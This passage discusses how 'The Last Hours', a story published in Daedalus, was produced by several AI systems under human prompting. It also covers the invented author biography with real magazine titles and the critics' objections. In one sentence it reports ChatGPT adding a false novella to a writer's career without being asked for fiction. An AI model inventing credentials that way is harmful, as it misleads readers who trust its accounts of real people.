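The editors published a record of how they made the story, which Felapton quotes at length. They began with a question they had sent to their human contributors, about keeping a sense of self when the virtual and real worlds merge. A system on MIT's closed platform produced the first draft and the title. A second program, Teach Anything AI, added material about Turing from an essay by the writer David Leavitt. The editors then told Claude to rewrite the story from Lian's point of view and remove the clichés. Claude left out important passages,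 so they told it to restore them. Later prompts added a scene based on E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" and a contrast between a physical and a digital Lian.

D'Ammassa (2026), in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*, adds that the journal's staff found a draft subpar, and that their comments and the human contributors' led to more prompts. "The Last Hours" is therefore weak evidence of what any one chatbot can do. At least three systems contributed to it, and people chose the sources, the narrator and the passages to restore. Readers can see much of that help in the record, whereas Gizmodo's readers had to take it on trust.

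All this effort did not remove the mannerisms. Lian's self-introduction begins "Not a keeper of stories, not a guardian of memory", then says what Lian is. Chatbots are notorious for denying one thing in order to announce another, and the chatbot did so here despite an explicit instruction to get rid of clichés. D'Ammassa calls the story "dross" and argues that prompting and choosing between drafts resembles editing, not writing. Rus and Scott are more cautious about their experiment than that verdict might suggest. They write in their introduction that "generation is not imagination", and they call the story a provocation.

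Felapton objects mainly to the author's biography. *Daedalus* credited the story to Bridget Voss, described as a former software engineer in Tucson with stories in *Clarkesworld*, *Strange Horizons* and *The Dark*. Those are real science-fiction and horror magazines, but Voss does not exist. *Clarkesworld* complained publicly that the journal had dragged all three into the affair. The magazine had particular reason to object because it had temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023, when people were sending it hundreds of machine-written stories. Felapton gives no opinion on the plot or the prose, but accepts that an issue on AI and fiction might reasonably include a machine-written story, and that repeated prompts and heavy editing are a way to avoid "obvious glurge".

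According to D'Ammassa, Claude wrote the biography too. It looks much like White's, with real titles making an invented career more believable. But the responsibility differs, because ChatGPT added a false novella to White's career without being asked for fiction, while the *Daedalus* editors knew that Voss was imaginary and chose to publish the biography.

The essay after the story reveals the invention. But Felapton points out that the story can circulate without the essay, and that Voss's separate author page stated the false credits as fact. A chatbot with web search could find that page and repeat the credits. It would then be repeating a learned society's error rather than confabulating.

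The false name also spoiled the experiment. Rus and Scott wanted to know whether readers respond differently when they know that the author is a machine. Porter and Machery had already tested this with poems. They told some readers that a person had written the poems, told others that AI had, and told a third group nothing. Readers gave lower ratings when they believed the author was AI. Some readers of *Daedalus* knew about Voss and others did not, but there was no way to compare the two groups.

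Felapton sees the affair as part of AI promoters' wider habit of needlessly angering people, and compares it to a proposal for a data centre in Katoomba, a bushfire-prone tourist town surrounded by a national park. Felapton thinks the editors may have had an interesting point about machine-written fiction, but that the invented credits gave people a separate and better reason to object. Felapton leaves open whether generative AI attracts people who make poor decisions or makes their decisions worse.
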